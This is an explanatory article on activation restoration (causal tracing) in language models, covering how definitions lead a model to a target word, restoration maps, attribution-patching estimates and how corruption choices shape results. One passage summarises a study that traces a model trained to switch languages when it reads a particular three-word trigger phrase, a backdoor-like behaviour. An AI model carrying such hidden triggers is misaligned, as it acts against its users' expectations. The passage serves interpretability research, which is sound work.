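# Activation restoration: finding which words of a definition a language model uses to recall the defined term

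## Definitions, target words and the parts of a language model

Activation restoration is an experimental method for finding which words of a definition, and which parts of a language model, lead the model to the defined term. A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Given the text "the boundary of a surface is often referred to as:", it may continue with "edge". *The Mechanics of Conceptual Interpretation in GPT Models* (Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas, 2024), the main study that applies the method to dictionary definitions, uses this example. "Edge" is the target word, which the model should produce, and "the boundary of a surface" is the definition. Much of the literature calls the target word the definiendum and the definition the definiens. The remaining words are a prompt phrase, which turns the definition into a sentence with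 a gap at the end.

The model could have produced that answer for several reasons. "Boundary" is close to a synonym of "edge", and the model may have needed nothing else. Or "boundary" alone might have led to "border", and "surface" changed the answer to "edge". The prompt phrase may also favour short, common nouns whatever comes before it. Saying that "boundary" drives the answer is a causal claim. It means that removing only the information this word supplies makes "edge" much less probable, and that restoring the information raises the probability again. A word can drive the answer to a greater or lesser degree, and an answer can depend on two words when neither is enough alone.

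### The structure of a definition

The classical form of a definition, which goes back to Aristotle, names the class something belongs to and then what sets it apart within that class, as in "A human is a rational animal". The word for the class is the category term (genus or supertype in the literature), and a word that sets the target apart is a distinguishing term, or differentia. In "a female horse", which defines "mare", the category term is "horse" and the distinguishing term is "female".

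Real dictionaries follow this pattern loosely. In *Categorization of Semantic Roles for Dictionary Definitions*, Silva, Handschuh and Freitas (2018) labelled 100 definitions drawn at random from the nouns and verbs of WordNet, a large lexical database of English. Ninety-nine had a category term; the exception, for the Tertiary period, gives only a span of years. The most common pattern was a category term followed by a distinguishing quality, with 27 cases, and the next was a category term followed by a distinguishing event, with 13. The sample contained 42 patterns, 29 of which occurred only once.

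The scheme has a dozen labels, which its authors call definitional semantic roles. Their definition of the Bartramian sandpiper, a wading bird, shows the main kinds together:

| Words in the definition | Role | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| large | differentia quality | distinguishing |
| plover-like | differentia quality | distinguishing |
| sandpiper | supertype | category |
| of North American fields and uplands | origin location | incidental |

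A differentia event is something that the entity does or takes part in, as in "a driver who obstructs others" for "roadhog". Times and places attached to such an event have their own roles, as do modifiers such as "very". Most of the other roles cover incidental details: a purpose, an associated fact, an opening like "any of several", or an adjective the definition doesn't need.

Words with the same grammatical role can be essential in one definition and not in another. "Large" counts as distinguishing for the sandpiper, but Silva and colleagues treat it as an accessory in the definition of *Allium* as a large genus of plants. They count "for drawing water" as essential to a water faucet, because a faucet that cannot draw water is not a water faucet. Reducing transmission errors is not essential to redundancy, because a repeated message is still redundant if it fails to reduce them. The labels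 therefore record a human judgement about what a definition needs, and a model's output may not depend on the words in the same proportions. For example, an incidental place name may narrow down the answer far more than a broad category term such as "person".

### How a definition passes through the model

A model of the GPT family, the kind used in most of this work, first splits the text into tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. The vectors then pass through a series of layers, each of which updates them. The vector at one token's position after one layer is called a hidden state. A prompt of *T* tokens in a model with *L* layers therefore has *T* × *L* hidden states, and an experimenter can read or overwrite any of them.

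Each layer has two working parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network). Their outputs add to the state that the previous layer left behind:

h(l) = h(l−1) + attention(l) + MLP(l)

Here h(l) is the hidden state at a given position after layer *l*. Because the update is a sum, whatever one layer adds stays in the hidden state unless a later layer cancels it.

For each position, attention computes a weight for that position and each one before it, then adds up transformed copies of their vectors in proportion to the weights. Several attention heads do this in parallel with different weights, and the layer combines their results. The MLP works on each position separately. In Aljaafari and colleagues' formulation, its input vector already includes the attention output of the same layer. The MLP multiplies this vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function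 and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Only attention therefore carries information from one position to another. An MLP at "boundary" could turn the vector there into something closer to "edge", but it could not bring in information from "surface".

Attention also works in only one direction, because the model sets each position's attention weights on all later positions to zero. During training, the model predicts the next token at every position of a text at once. If a position could draw on the one after it, the model would learn to copy the correct answer from the input. The restriction remains in place after training.

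At "boundary", the hidden state in every layer can carry information only about "the" and "boundary", so it is the same vector whether the text continues "of a surface" or "of a country". The state at "surface" can combine both content words from the first layer onwards. The two most common patterns in the WordNet sample put the category term first. In those definitions, the state at the category term never contains the distinguishing information that follows, so the model can combine the two only at later words. "A female horse" has the opposite order, so the state at "horse" may already carry information about "female" as well as "horse".

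The definition can affect the first token of the answer only through the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, which is the colon in the example. This token's position is called the answer position. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state there into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. "Edge" is the model's first choice if it has the highest probability.

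### The reverse dictionary task

The reverse dictionary task is to produce a word from its definition. Almeman and Espinosa-Anke (2025) list accessibility, translation and writing support among its practical uses. Researchers also use the task to test how well a system combines the meanings of several words.

Hill, Cho and colleagues (2015), in *Learning to Understand Phrases by Embedding the Dictionary*, trained neural networks to match definitions to words, using about 900,000 pairs of words and definitions. Given "a tall, long-necked, spotted ruminant of Africa", a network had to compute a vector close to the one for "giraffe". They compared recurrent networks, which take in the words in order, with a bag-of-words model, which adds up the word vectors and ignores their order. Access to word order made almost no difference. On 500 WordNet definitions of words absent from training, the best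 recurrent network placed the target word among its first ten candidates 44% of the time, and the best bag-of-words model did so 46% of the time. On 200 descriptions written by volunteers, the figures were 38% and 36%.

Language models can name the word that matches a description without special training if the prompt shows them what to do. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tested 15 openly available models. Each prompt listed between 1 and 48 examples, each written as a description, an arrow and the matching word, and ended with a new description and an arrow. The descriptions and words came mainly from THINGS, a database of 1,854 concrete objects, and an answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched the expected word or a listed synonym. With 24 examples, accuracy ranged from 46.5% for the smallest Pythia model to 78.3% for LLaMA2-13B. Accuracy was about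 25 percentage points lower on average with a plain-language prompt that had no examples.

Models recall words for concrete objects more easily than other words. Across all 117,659 words in WordNet, the six models the team tested scored between 12.8% and 40.8%. They did badly on rare words and on very common ones such as "have" and "take", which have many senses and are hard to describe.

*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same group, centred on LLaMA3-70B, a 2024 model. The model's accuracy on THINGS rose from 79.5% with one example to 89.5% with 24, and more examples added little beyond that. On 21,402 WordNet concepts it reached 71.6%. Part of the gain over the earlier 40.8% probably reflects an easier test, because the later list included only words for which psychologists have collected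 ratings, and the examples in the prompt also came from WordNet. Current models may well score higher than any of these.

Both papers also examined whether the model's internal vectors reflect what people know about the objects. They used the vector at the final arrow, which is the answer position in this format. The 2024 paper took this vector from the last layer, and the 2025 paper took it from the next-to-last.

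- **Categories.** Assigning each object to the category with the nearest average vector gave the human label about 90% of the time in both studies. Static word vectors, which give a word the same vector in every context, reached 78%.
- **Features.** In 2024 the researchers trained a classifier for each of 257 yes-or-no features, such as living under water. The average F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, was about 80 out of 100.
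- **Scales.** In 2025 they used the vectors to rank animals by speed, clothing by age and so on. The rankings correlated with human ratings at above 0.5 for 48 of 52 such scales.
- **Similarity.** Asked in effect which of three objects is the odd one out, the 2025 vectors agreed with people 52.4% of the time. People's agreement with one another puts the ceiling at 67.7%, and the vectors did worst where colour or texture decided the human choice.

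### Success at the task and the words behind it

The accuracy figures do not show which words of a definition a model relied on. Exact-match scoring depends only on the output, and a model can produce the same output in different ways. One model might produce "giraffe" by combining every word in the definition, another by using only "long-necked" and "Africa", and both would be scored as correct.

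When Xu and colleagues put the words of each description into random order, LLaMA3-70B still found the target word 77.5% of the time, compared with 89.5% for the intact text. So grammatical structure accounts for some of the performance, but for most definitions the words are enough in any order. This fits the bag-of-words result from a decade earlier. Because a shuffled definition still contains all its words, the test cannot show which ones matter.

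A model may also draw on more than the definition to find the answer. WordNet's definitions are public, and a model may have seen many of them word for word in training, so a distinctive fragment could be enough to recall the rest. Memorization cannot fully explain the results, because LLaMA3-70B still scored 83.0% on new descriptions that GPT-3.5 had written for the same objects. The examples in the prompt also affect the answer. When Xu and colleagues paired the example descriptions with wrong words in their 2024 experiments, LLaMA2-13B fell from 78.3% to 0.1%, even though the final description was intact. Pythia-12B fell only from 63.8% to 46.3%. The influence of the same definition evidently varies widely with the model and the surrounding text.

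A classifier trained on hidden states could test whether the state at the answer position still contains "surface" or "boundary", but this would show only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. The experimenter trains the classifier separately from the model, so it can pick up any regularity in the vector, including ones that don't affect what the model computes next.

A control condition in the 2024 paper shows that a model can encode information its task does not require. The prompt paired each word with itself, so the correct continuation was a copy. Copying "jellyfish" does not require knowing that jellyfish live under water, yet classifiers recovered such features from LLaMA2-13B almost as well in the copying condition (F1 of 79.3) as in the reverse dictionary condition (80.7). Xu and colleagues concede in the 2025 paper that models "do not necessarily draw on these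 representations" when they generate ordinary text, and the 2024 paper lists the lack of a mechanistic explanation among its limitations.

To show that a model uses a piece of information, we have to change that information inside the network and see whether the output changes too. In activation restoration, we damage the definition until the model no longer produces "edge", then put back hidden states from the intact run to see which ones bring the word back.

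## The three runs and the arithmetic of restoration

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed activation restoration for factual statements such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle". They called it causal tracing. For a definition, it has four steps:

1. In the clean run, give the model "the boundary of a surface is often referred to as:" and save the hidden state at every position and layer. Record the probability of "edge" at the answer position.
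2. In the corrupted run, use the same prompt but damage the definition before the first layer. Meng and colleagues add random noise to the vectors that the model has looked up for the chosen tokens, which here are "the boundary of a surface". All layers then compute as usual, and the probability of "edge" should drop.
3. In a restored run, repeat the corrupted run with the same noise up to layer *l*. At position *i*, overwrite the hidden state with the one saved from the clean run. Let the later layers compute from there without further interference, and record the probability of "edge" again.
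4. Repeat step 3 for every position and layer. The results fill a grid, the restoration map, which researchers usually draw as a heatmap.

Meng and colleagues draw the noise from a normal distribution whose spread is three times that of the model's token vectors. Damaging the definition in a different way, or using a score other than the probability, can change the map.

Step 3 overwrites a single vector. Suppose we restore the clean state at "boundary" after layer 5. The states at "surface" and the colon are still corrupted, but from layer 6 onwards, attention can carry information to them from "boundary". If enough of it reaches the colon, "edge" becomes probable again. The restored state also becomes partly corrupted, because layer 6 adds an attention output to it that draws partly on the corrupted "the" before it. A restored run therefore measures how far one clean state brings the answer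 back in an otherwise corrupted run.

The grid also includes the prompt phrase, "is often referred to as:", although the experimenter adds no noise there. After the first layer, the phrase's states differ between the clean and corrupted runs because attention has carried over the effects of the noise in the definition.

### The size of an effect

Let P_clean and P_corrupted be the target word's probability in the clean and the corrupted run, and let P_restored(i, l) be its probability after restoration at position *i* and layer *l*. The standard measures are:

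total effect = P_clean − P_corrupted

indirect effect(i, l) = P_restored(i, l) − P_corrupted

normalised recovery(i, l) = indirect effect(i, l) / total effect

The average indirect effect is the mean of the indirect effects at corresponding states across many definitions. Definitions differ in length, so the experimenter has to choose which positions to match across them, such as the category term or the last token of the definition.

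In an example with invented numbers, the model gives "edge" a probability of 0.60 in the clean run and 0.05 in the corrupted run, so the total effect is 0.55.

| State restored | Probability of "edge" | Indirect effect | Normalised recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| "boundary", early layer | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| "surface", early layer | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| answer position, final layer | 0.60 | 0.55 | 1.00 |

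With the rest of the definition still corrupted, restoring the early state at "boundary" brings back three fifths of the lost probability, compared with about a tenth for the state at "surface".

The recoveries of 0.60 and 0.09 come from separate runs, and the values in a map need not add up to 1. Restoring both words together could recover much more than 0.69 if recall depends on their combination. States in neighbouring layers at one position also hold much of the same information, so adding up a column would count that information many times. A recovery can be negative, if the restored state makes "edge" even less probable, and it can exceed 1.

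Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, normalise because the gap between the clean and corrupted probabilities varies widely between the models they compare. They compute the ratio for each fact and then average the ratios. Suppose a second invented definition has a clean probability of 0.10, a corrupted probability of 0.05 and a restored probability of 0.10 at the corresponding early state. Its indirect effect is 0.05, but its normalised recovery is 1. Averaging this recovery with the 0.60 for "edge" gives 0.80, whereas dividing the average indirect effect by the average total effect gives 0.63. An average of ratios gives every definition the same weight, including those whose target word the model hardly predicted even in the clean run.

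The ratio is unstable when the gap is very small and undefined when the gap is zero, so the experimenter has to check that the corruption worked. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) traced facts about capital cities in several languages. Some languages needed more noise than others because the model was more confident in them. The team made sure that every probability fell below a set threshold before comparing the maps.

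The model must also complete the prompt correctly in the clean run. Gupta, Mondal and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Common Sense in Transformers*, applied causal tracing to GPT-2 models that had to judge whether statements such as "Sunglasses block sun" are plausible. The models did poorly without extra training, and their traces showed clear patterns only after the researchers had trained them on the task. A model that is close to guessing on the intact prompt is also close to guessing on the corrupted one, which leaves little for a restored state to recover. For this reason researchers usually trace only prompts that the model completes correctly, so a map of definitions made this way leaves out those the model failed on.

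### Cells with a known value

The last row of the table can be worked out without an experiment. The model computes its prediction from a single vector, the final layer's hidden state at the answer position. If the experimenter replaces that vector with its clean value, the last step of the computation has the same input as in the clean run and gives the same probabilities. So P_restored equals P_clean, and the normalised recovery is exactly 1. This is true for any model, definition or corruption, so it isn't evidence about how the model recalls "edge".

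Several other cells are just as predictable. Restoring the final layer's state at any position other than the answer position has no effect, because no later layer can carry the information to the answer position. Restoring states in the text before the definition also has no effect, because those tokens cannot attend to the corrupted tokens after them, so their states are identical in both runs. Restoring the colon's vector before the first layer does nothing either, because no noise was added to it. Recovery at the answer position must therefore rise from 0 at the input to 1 at the final layer. It is usually high in the last few layers too, because few layers remain to mix the corrupted information back in.

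Meng and colleagues call the strong effect near the prediction "unsurprising", and Park and Jo expect it because the model's prediction comes from there. The layer where this effect begins to rise is informative, and so are the positions that had the effect before that layer.

Nanda's *Attribution Patching* gives an example with GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", and the answer is "Mary". The corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with "Mary", so the answer becomes "John". In the early layers, restoring the clean state at the replaced name brings back the answer "Mary". Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moves abruptly to the last token, without passing through the words in between. Nanda points out that the map follows information about which name came second. It doesn't show what the model computes from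 that information.

### Origins and names

The terms "total effect" and "indirect effect" come from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that studies how a cause produces its result through intermediate steps. In a 2001 example from the causality researcher Judea Pearl, a drug causes headaches, so patients take aspirin, which also affects the disease the drug treats. The drug then has a direct effect on the disease and an indirect effect through the aspirin, the mediator.

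In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues studied gender bias in GPT-2 by treating parts of the model as mediators. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. Vig and colleagues defined the total effect as the proportional change in this ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

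To find a neuron's indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the text and set only that neuron to the value it has when the text contains "man". To find its direct effect, they changed the text to "man" and held the neuron at its "nurse" value. Mediation analysis is in one respect easier with a model than with patients, because an experimenter can run the same model on the same text under any intervention, while a doctor can't observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

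Activation restoration measures an indirect effect in this sense, because the definition stays corrupted while one state is set to the value it would have with the intact definition. Meng and colleagues measured the change in probability as a difference instead of a ratio, and tested whole hidden states as well as the outputs of MLPs and attention. They left out the direct effect, which they found noisy and uninformative.

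Activation patching is the general name for experiments that replace an internal state in one run with a state from another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists causal tracing, interchange intervention and resample ablation as other names for it. Neither run has to be corrupted. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), the experimenter takes a state from the run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and puts it into the run on "The Colosseum is in" to see whether the model's answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris". Patching can also go in the opposite direction to restoration and put corrupted states into a clean run. *What is activation patching?*, part of the graphpatch software guide, distinguishes patching from ablation, which usually means setting a state to a constant such as zero or an average. Usage varies, though, and the guide also treats the two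 words as interchangeable.

### The number of runs

A prompt of 20 tokens in a model with 28 layers has 20 × 28 = 560 hidden states. A full map therefore takes 560 restored runs, in addition to the clean run and the corrupted run. Also restoring the MLP outputs and the attention outputs takes another 560 runs each, for a total of 1,680 with one sample of noise. Averaging over ten noise samples per definition raises the total to 16,800 restored runs, and 1,000 definitions take 16.8 million.

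A restored run is identical to the corrupted run up to layer *l*, so an experimenter who has saved the corrupted states can start at layer *l* and skip about half of the computation on average. The final layer's row needs no runs. With these savings, the exact method is feasible with a modest amount of compute for short prompts and whole hidden states.

The network has far more small parts, such as neurons, than large ones. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate in *AtP* that a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position. That is too many to run the model once for each.

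### The gradient shortcut

Attribution patching, which Nanda introduced, estimates all the effects together without any restored runs. It uses the gradient of the score, which gives, for each number in a hidden state, how fast the score would rise if that number rose slightly. The estimate is:

indirect effect(i, l) ≈ (h_clean − h_corrupted) · g

Here h_clean and h_corrupted are the states at position *i* after layer *l* in the clean and corrupted runs, and g is the gradient at that state in the corrupted run. The dot means multiplying each difference by its rate and adding up the products. One backward pass, a computation that works from the score back through the layers, gives the gradient at every state, so the whole map takes two ordinary runs and one backward pass. Nanda estimates that a backward pass takes about as much compute as two runs, which makes the total equivalent to about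 four runs instead of 560.

The estimate assumes that the score keeps rising at its initial rate as the state moves from its corrupted to its clean value. In the invented example, restoring "boundary" raised the probability of "edge" from 0.05 to 0.38, a true effect of 0.33. In log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), that is a rise of 2.45, from −2.94 to −0.49. If the log-odds rise evenly as the state changes, the probability rises slowly near 0 and faster towards the middle of its range. At 0.05 it rises by only 0.0475 per unit of log-odds, so the estimate is 0.0475 × 2.45, or 0.12, about a third of the true effect. Using the rate at 0.38 instead gives an estimate of 0.58. The conversion to probabilities causes all of the error in this example, and a real network adds many other non-linear steps.

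Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, compared the estimates with exact effects for individual connections between components. The estimates agreed weakly with the exact effects (R² = 0.27) and were about twice as large. They took the gradient in the clean run. In an extreme case they examined, the effect levelled off as the activation moved towards its corrupted value, so a straight line from the clean value overestimated the effect, as in the calculation that gave 0.58.

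Nanda found the approximation decent for small changes, such as the output of one attention head, and bad for whole hidden states. This seriously limits its use for restoration maps, whose basic unit is the whole hidden state. Its reliability also varies between models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) examines two models that turn images and written instructions into robot movements. In one of them, π0.5, gradient estimates had no significant correlation with exact effects (r = 0.09).

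Kramár and colleagues identified two situations in which the gradient misses important components. One is saturated attention, where an attention weight is almost 0 or almost 1. A slight change in the inputs then barely moves the weight, so the gradient is close to zero even if a full replacement would change the weight completely. For this case, they recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for what follows, which takes less compute than two extra runs.

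The other is cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output and its effect through later layers. If the direct effect is 0.50 and the effect through later layers is −0.45, the true total is 0.05. If the gradient overstates the second effect by a tenth, the estimated total falls to 0.005. To reduce this error, they block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the sizes of the resulting estimates, which takes one backward pass per layer. They then test the top-ranked components by exact patching, and patch random groups of the others to estimate how large an effect they may have missed.

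Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to the response of the later network as a whole. They split it into a curvature term and a remainder:

error = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

Here δ is the difference between the two states, and H (the Hessian) describes how the gradient changes as the state changes. Adding the curvature term to the estimate corrects most of the error when δ is small. In the "edge" example, it raises the estimate from 0.12 to 0.25. If δ is large, the correction can overshoot, so the path is also split into several steps and each step is corrected. With two steps, the estimate for "edge" is 0.32.

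A large curvature term relative to the first estimate is also a sign that the estimate may be inaccurate. For "edge" this ratio is 1.1. In tests on Pythia-410M, flagging components with a ratio above 0.3 caught 89% of those whose estimates were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components were that far off.

The table below gives some of their results. Each figure is the average error for the five components with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects. The name task is the one with John and Mary.

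| Model and task | Uncorrected | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

The correction works well on names, apart from the single step on Pythia-410M, but hardly helps with factual recall. Recalling a word from its definition is probably more like factual recall than like choosing between two names in the prompt, so the method's best results may not carry over to definitions. The correction also takes one forward and two backward passes for each component, whereas an exact restored run needs only a forward pass. For a map of 560 hidden states, exact restoration takes less compute and has no approximation error.

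Other corrections take the gradient at points other than the start. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over several points along the path, and in Zhang and Wang's comparison this was about as accurate as the multi-step correction. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that a single gradient taken halfway comes closer to the exact effect than one taken at the start. In the "edge" example, the halfway gradient gives 0.32. But an experimenter who moves each state separately then needs a new gradient for each one, which loses the shortcut's main advantage.

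*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) uses a few exact runs to correct the fast estimates. Within one prompt, many components' errors have the same sign. The paper's method, Guided-AP, measures a small sample of components exactly and adds their median error to the estimates for the rest. On Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to check the largest estimates exactly.

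The gain was larger for effects averaged over many prompts. A component's error tends to recur across prompts, so exact measurements on some prompts can correct the average for others. In factual completion, this correction reduced the error of the averages by 75% to 79%. Zhang and colleagues project that within a few thousand prompts the method saves more computation than the exact measurements require, so it would suit a survey of attention heads across a whole dictionary better than a close study of a few definitions.

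## How the corruption and the score change the result

Exact restoration and its faster estimates both measure the difference between two runs, so their results depend on how the experimenter corrupts the definition and which score represents a correct answer. Changing either the corruption or the score can move the peak of a restoration map from one word to another.

### What each corruption removes

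Meng and colleagues add noise with three times the spread of the token vectors, which obscures the word without fully erasing it. If the numbers in a vector vary independently, a tenth of the noisy vector's variance still comes from the original word, and the noisy vector correlates with the original at about 0.32. Two unrelated vectors of 1,600 numbers, the size that GPT-2 XL uses, rarely correlate at more than 0.05, so the word remains identifiable in principle. How much of it the model can still use depends on the noise level. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that with slightly less noise than usual, the model may still complete the prompt correctly. The noisy vectors also don't correspond to any token, so they are unlike anything the model processed in training.

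Replacement swaps a word for a related one, for example changing "the boundary of a surface" to "the boundary of a country". This removes only the information that separates "surface" from "country". Both runs still have the word "boundary", the same grammar and the same prompt phrase. The corrupted prompt is ordinary English, so its hidden states are of a kind the model produces all the time.

The two prompts need the same number of tokens, because restoration copies the state at position *i* in one run to position *i* in the other. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how models recover from damaged inputs, therefore patches only replacements and misspellings that keep the length the same, not dropped words or added distractors. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, can generate replacements. One of its strategies picks a word with the same part of speech and checks that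 it is also a single token. It also logs a warning if both prompts have the same answer, because then there is nothing to restore. Replacing "surface" with "plane" could easily produce such a pair, since "edge" fits both.

Other methods overwrite a vector with a value unrelated to the original word: zeros, an average over many inputs, or the vector from a randomly chosen input (resampling). All of these remove everything the vector held about the word. Zeros and averages may not resemble any real state. A resampled vector is real but carries another word's meaning, so a definition made of resampled words might not make sense. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026), which studies models that write equations to fit data, avoids zeros and noise because they produce unfamiliar states. It instead uses averages over 1,000 training equations, averages over versions of the input with a different operator,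 and the value for the most closely related operator.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of damage that a replacement value can do. It deletes the original information, and it can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. The model may treat the input as a different one, or receive a contradictory mixture that it never learned to handle. To keep spoofing low, they look for the constant that does the least harm:

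a* = the value of a that minimises the average of loss(M(x, a), M(x))

Here M(x) is the model's normal prediction for input x, and M(x, a) is its prediction when the chosen component has the value a. The average is over many inputs, and a* is the same for all of them, so it contains no information about any particular input. If another uninformative value does more damage than a*, the extra damage must come from spoofing.

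When Li and Janson overwrote parts of GPT-2 Small in clean runs, the optimal constant a* for the median component did 11% as much damage as zeros, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as averages. The method guarantees that a* does little harm, but not that it resembles a normal state. An experimenter can test for that resemblance separately. For reward models, which rate other models' answers, Nadaf's *reward-lens* library (2026) measures how far a patched state lies from a sample of normal ones.

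### Noise against replacement

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared noise and replacement on models of up to 6 billion parameters. For factual recall they used GPT-2 XL and 145 pairs of equal-length prompts like "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". They restored the MLP outputs at the last token of the subject, five adjacent layers at a time.

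The effect had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak hardly stood out with replacement. Across the window sizes tested, the peak was two to five times as high with noise. The noise result agrees with Meng and colleagues' finding that early and middle MLPs are important for recalling facts.

Which corruption gives the sharper peak depends on the task. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, replacing the two numbers gave effects up to four times as concentrated as adding noise did, while on multiplication the two methods gave nearly the same result. Zhang and Nanda don't go so far as to call the peak under noise an illusion, but an experimenter can't predict which corruption will produce the stronger peak on a new task.

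Their tests on the John and Mary sentences suggest what noise disrupts. GPT-2 Small has a few attention heads that copy a name to the answer. In clean prompts, these heads gave "Mary" 58% of their attention on average. When the second "John" was changed to "Mary", the heads showed the same pattern with the names swapped. When noise corrupted the second "John", they gave 26% of their attention to "Mary" and 21% to "John".

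Zhang and Nanda then restored an earlier group of heads whose output determines which name the copying heads avoid. Under replacement, this brought back the full preference for "Mary" over "John" (a normalised recovery of 1.04), but under noise the recovery was only 0.49. The restored heads received the same clean values in both cases, so the difference must come from the surrounding states. They suspect that noise sends additional corrupted information into the copying heads.

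Noise also made one helpful head in the first layer look harmful. In clean prompts, this head detects that "John" appears twice. It reads the token vectors almost directly, so noise on the second "John" stops it from working.

The two methods also disagreed when the model had to complete "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a later year. Zhang and Nanda describe the sets of heads that the methods found as mostly disjoint, and the results under noise as extremely noisy. When heads were scored by logit difference, the methods shared three of their five helpful heads, but three heads appeared harmful only under noise.

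The choice of words to corrupt matters as much as the method. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John", their maps missed at least two of the three main copying heads. When they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary", their maps showed all three heads for five of the six combinations of method and score. Corrupting the repeated name traces how the model decides which name to give, while corrupting the first two names traces how it carries the names themselves.

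In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of corruption in an 8-billion-parameter model. Its developers had trained it to switch from English to French when it read a particular phrase of three Latin words. The researchers corrupted this phrase with either noise or random common words such as "the" and "of", then restored the hidden state at its last token. At layers 7, 15 and 31, recovery differed by no more than about three percentage points between the two methods. At layer 3, recovery was 1% with noise and 47% with common words.

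Kulumba and colleagues' explanation for the gap is that attention heads in layers 4 to 7 still have to combine the restored state with the rest of the phrase, which noise has made incoherent. This is plausible, and in 6 of 10 trial outputs noise had made the model write repeated characters or fragments of code.

Their numbers don't fit their further conclusion that noise inflates recovery by widening the gap between the clean and corrupted scores. The median corrupted score was −0.9 with noise and −2.4 with common words, compared with about 5.5 for the intact phrase, so the gap was narrower with noise. At layer 3, where the methods disagreed, noise gave the lower recovery.

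Zhang and Nanda recommend replacement when a suitable pair of prompts exists, and noise otherwise. Researchers still use noise, partly because it needs no second prompt. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), which traces how an analyst's presentation influences a model's numerical estimates, adds noise to the whole presentation.

### Optimal ablation in causal tracing

Li and Janson also repeated causal tracing on GPT-2 XL with an optimal constant in place of noise. They trained the constant on 60% of their factual prompts and compared the two methods on the rest. The correct answer had an average probability of 30.6% in the clean run, 12.3% with noise and 8.7% with the constant. The constant contains nothing about the subject, so the higher probability with noise suggests that the model could still use some information about the subject despite the noise.

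The maps differed most in their contrast. The table shows how much of the lost probability returned when Li and Janson restored the attention outputs of five adjacent layers at the answer position.

| Layers restored | Noise | Optimal constant |
|---|---|---|
| best window | 20.2% | 42.6% |
| windows centred on layers 15–23, average | 7.0% | 1.7% |

The strongest window with the constant covered layers 30 to 34. It also restored more in absolute terms, about 9 percentage points of probability compared with about 4, so its higher percentage doesn't come from the change in the denominator. Optimal ablation also detected single layers. Restoring the attention output of layer 30, 32 or 34 alone brought back more than 8%.

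Part of the improvement comes from how they set up the test. They trained the constant used for the corruption to minimise the probability still missing *after* restoration. This is a reasonable way to measure what a component can contribute, but it favours high recoveries. It doesn't favour low values in the middle layers, so the lower row of the table is the more convincing result.

An experimenter would have to train such constants on a large set of definitions and decide whether "a", "horse" and "of" should all receive the same constant.

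### The size of the window

Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of several adjacent MLPs together, because single layers had only small effects. To test what this does to the map, Zhang and Nanda restored each MLP in GPT-2 XL separately and added up the effects of neighbouring layers. If the layers contributed independently, the sum would match the effect of restoring them jointly. The joint effect was larger at its peak:

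| Window | Joint peak relative to the summed peak |
|---|---|
| 3 layers | 1.40 |
| 5 layers | 1.75 |
| 10 layers | 1.59 |

These figures use noise as the corruption and probability as the score. Restoring single layers gave only a weak peak near layer 15. Zhang and Nanda suggest two reasons why restoring a window of layers has a stronger effect. Clean outputs throughout the window may keep corrupted information from entering between layers, or the layers may together complete a step that none can complete alone. Scoring by probability can add to the effect because probability rises slowly near 0.

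A tall peak in a windowed map is therefore evidence about the window as a whole. It could come from one strong layer or from five weak ones, and only the single-layer map can show which. Zhang and Nanda advise starting with single layers and using windows only when the effects are too small to see.

### Corrupting a definition

The name of a landmark takes up a few tokens, while the definition of the Bartramian sandpiper, "large plover-like sandpiper of North American fields and uplands", has nine words and more than nine tokens. Adding noise to the whole definition removes the bird's size, class and habitat, along with the grammar that connects them.

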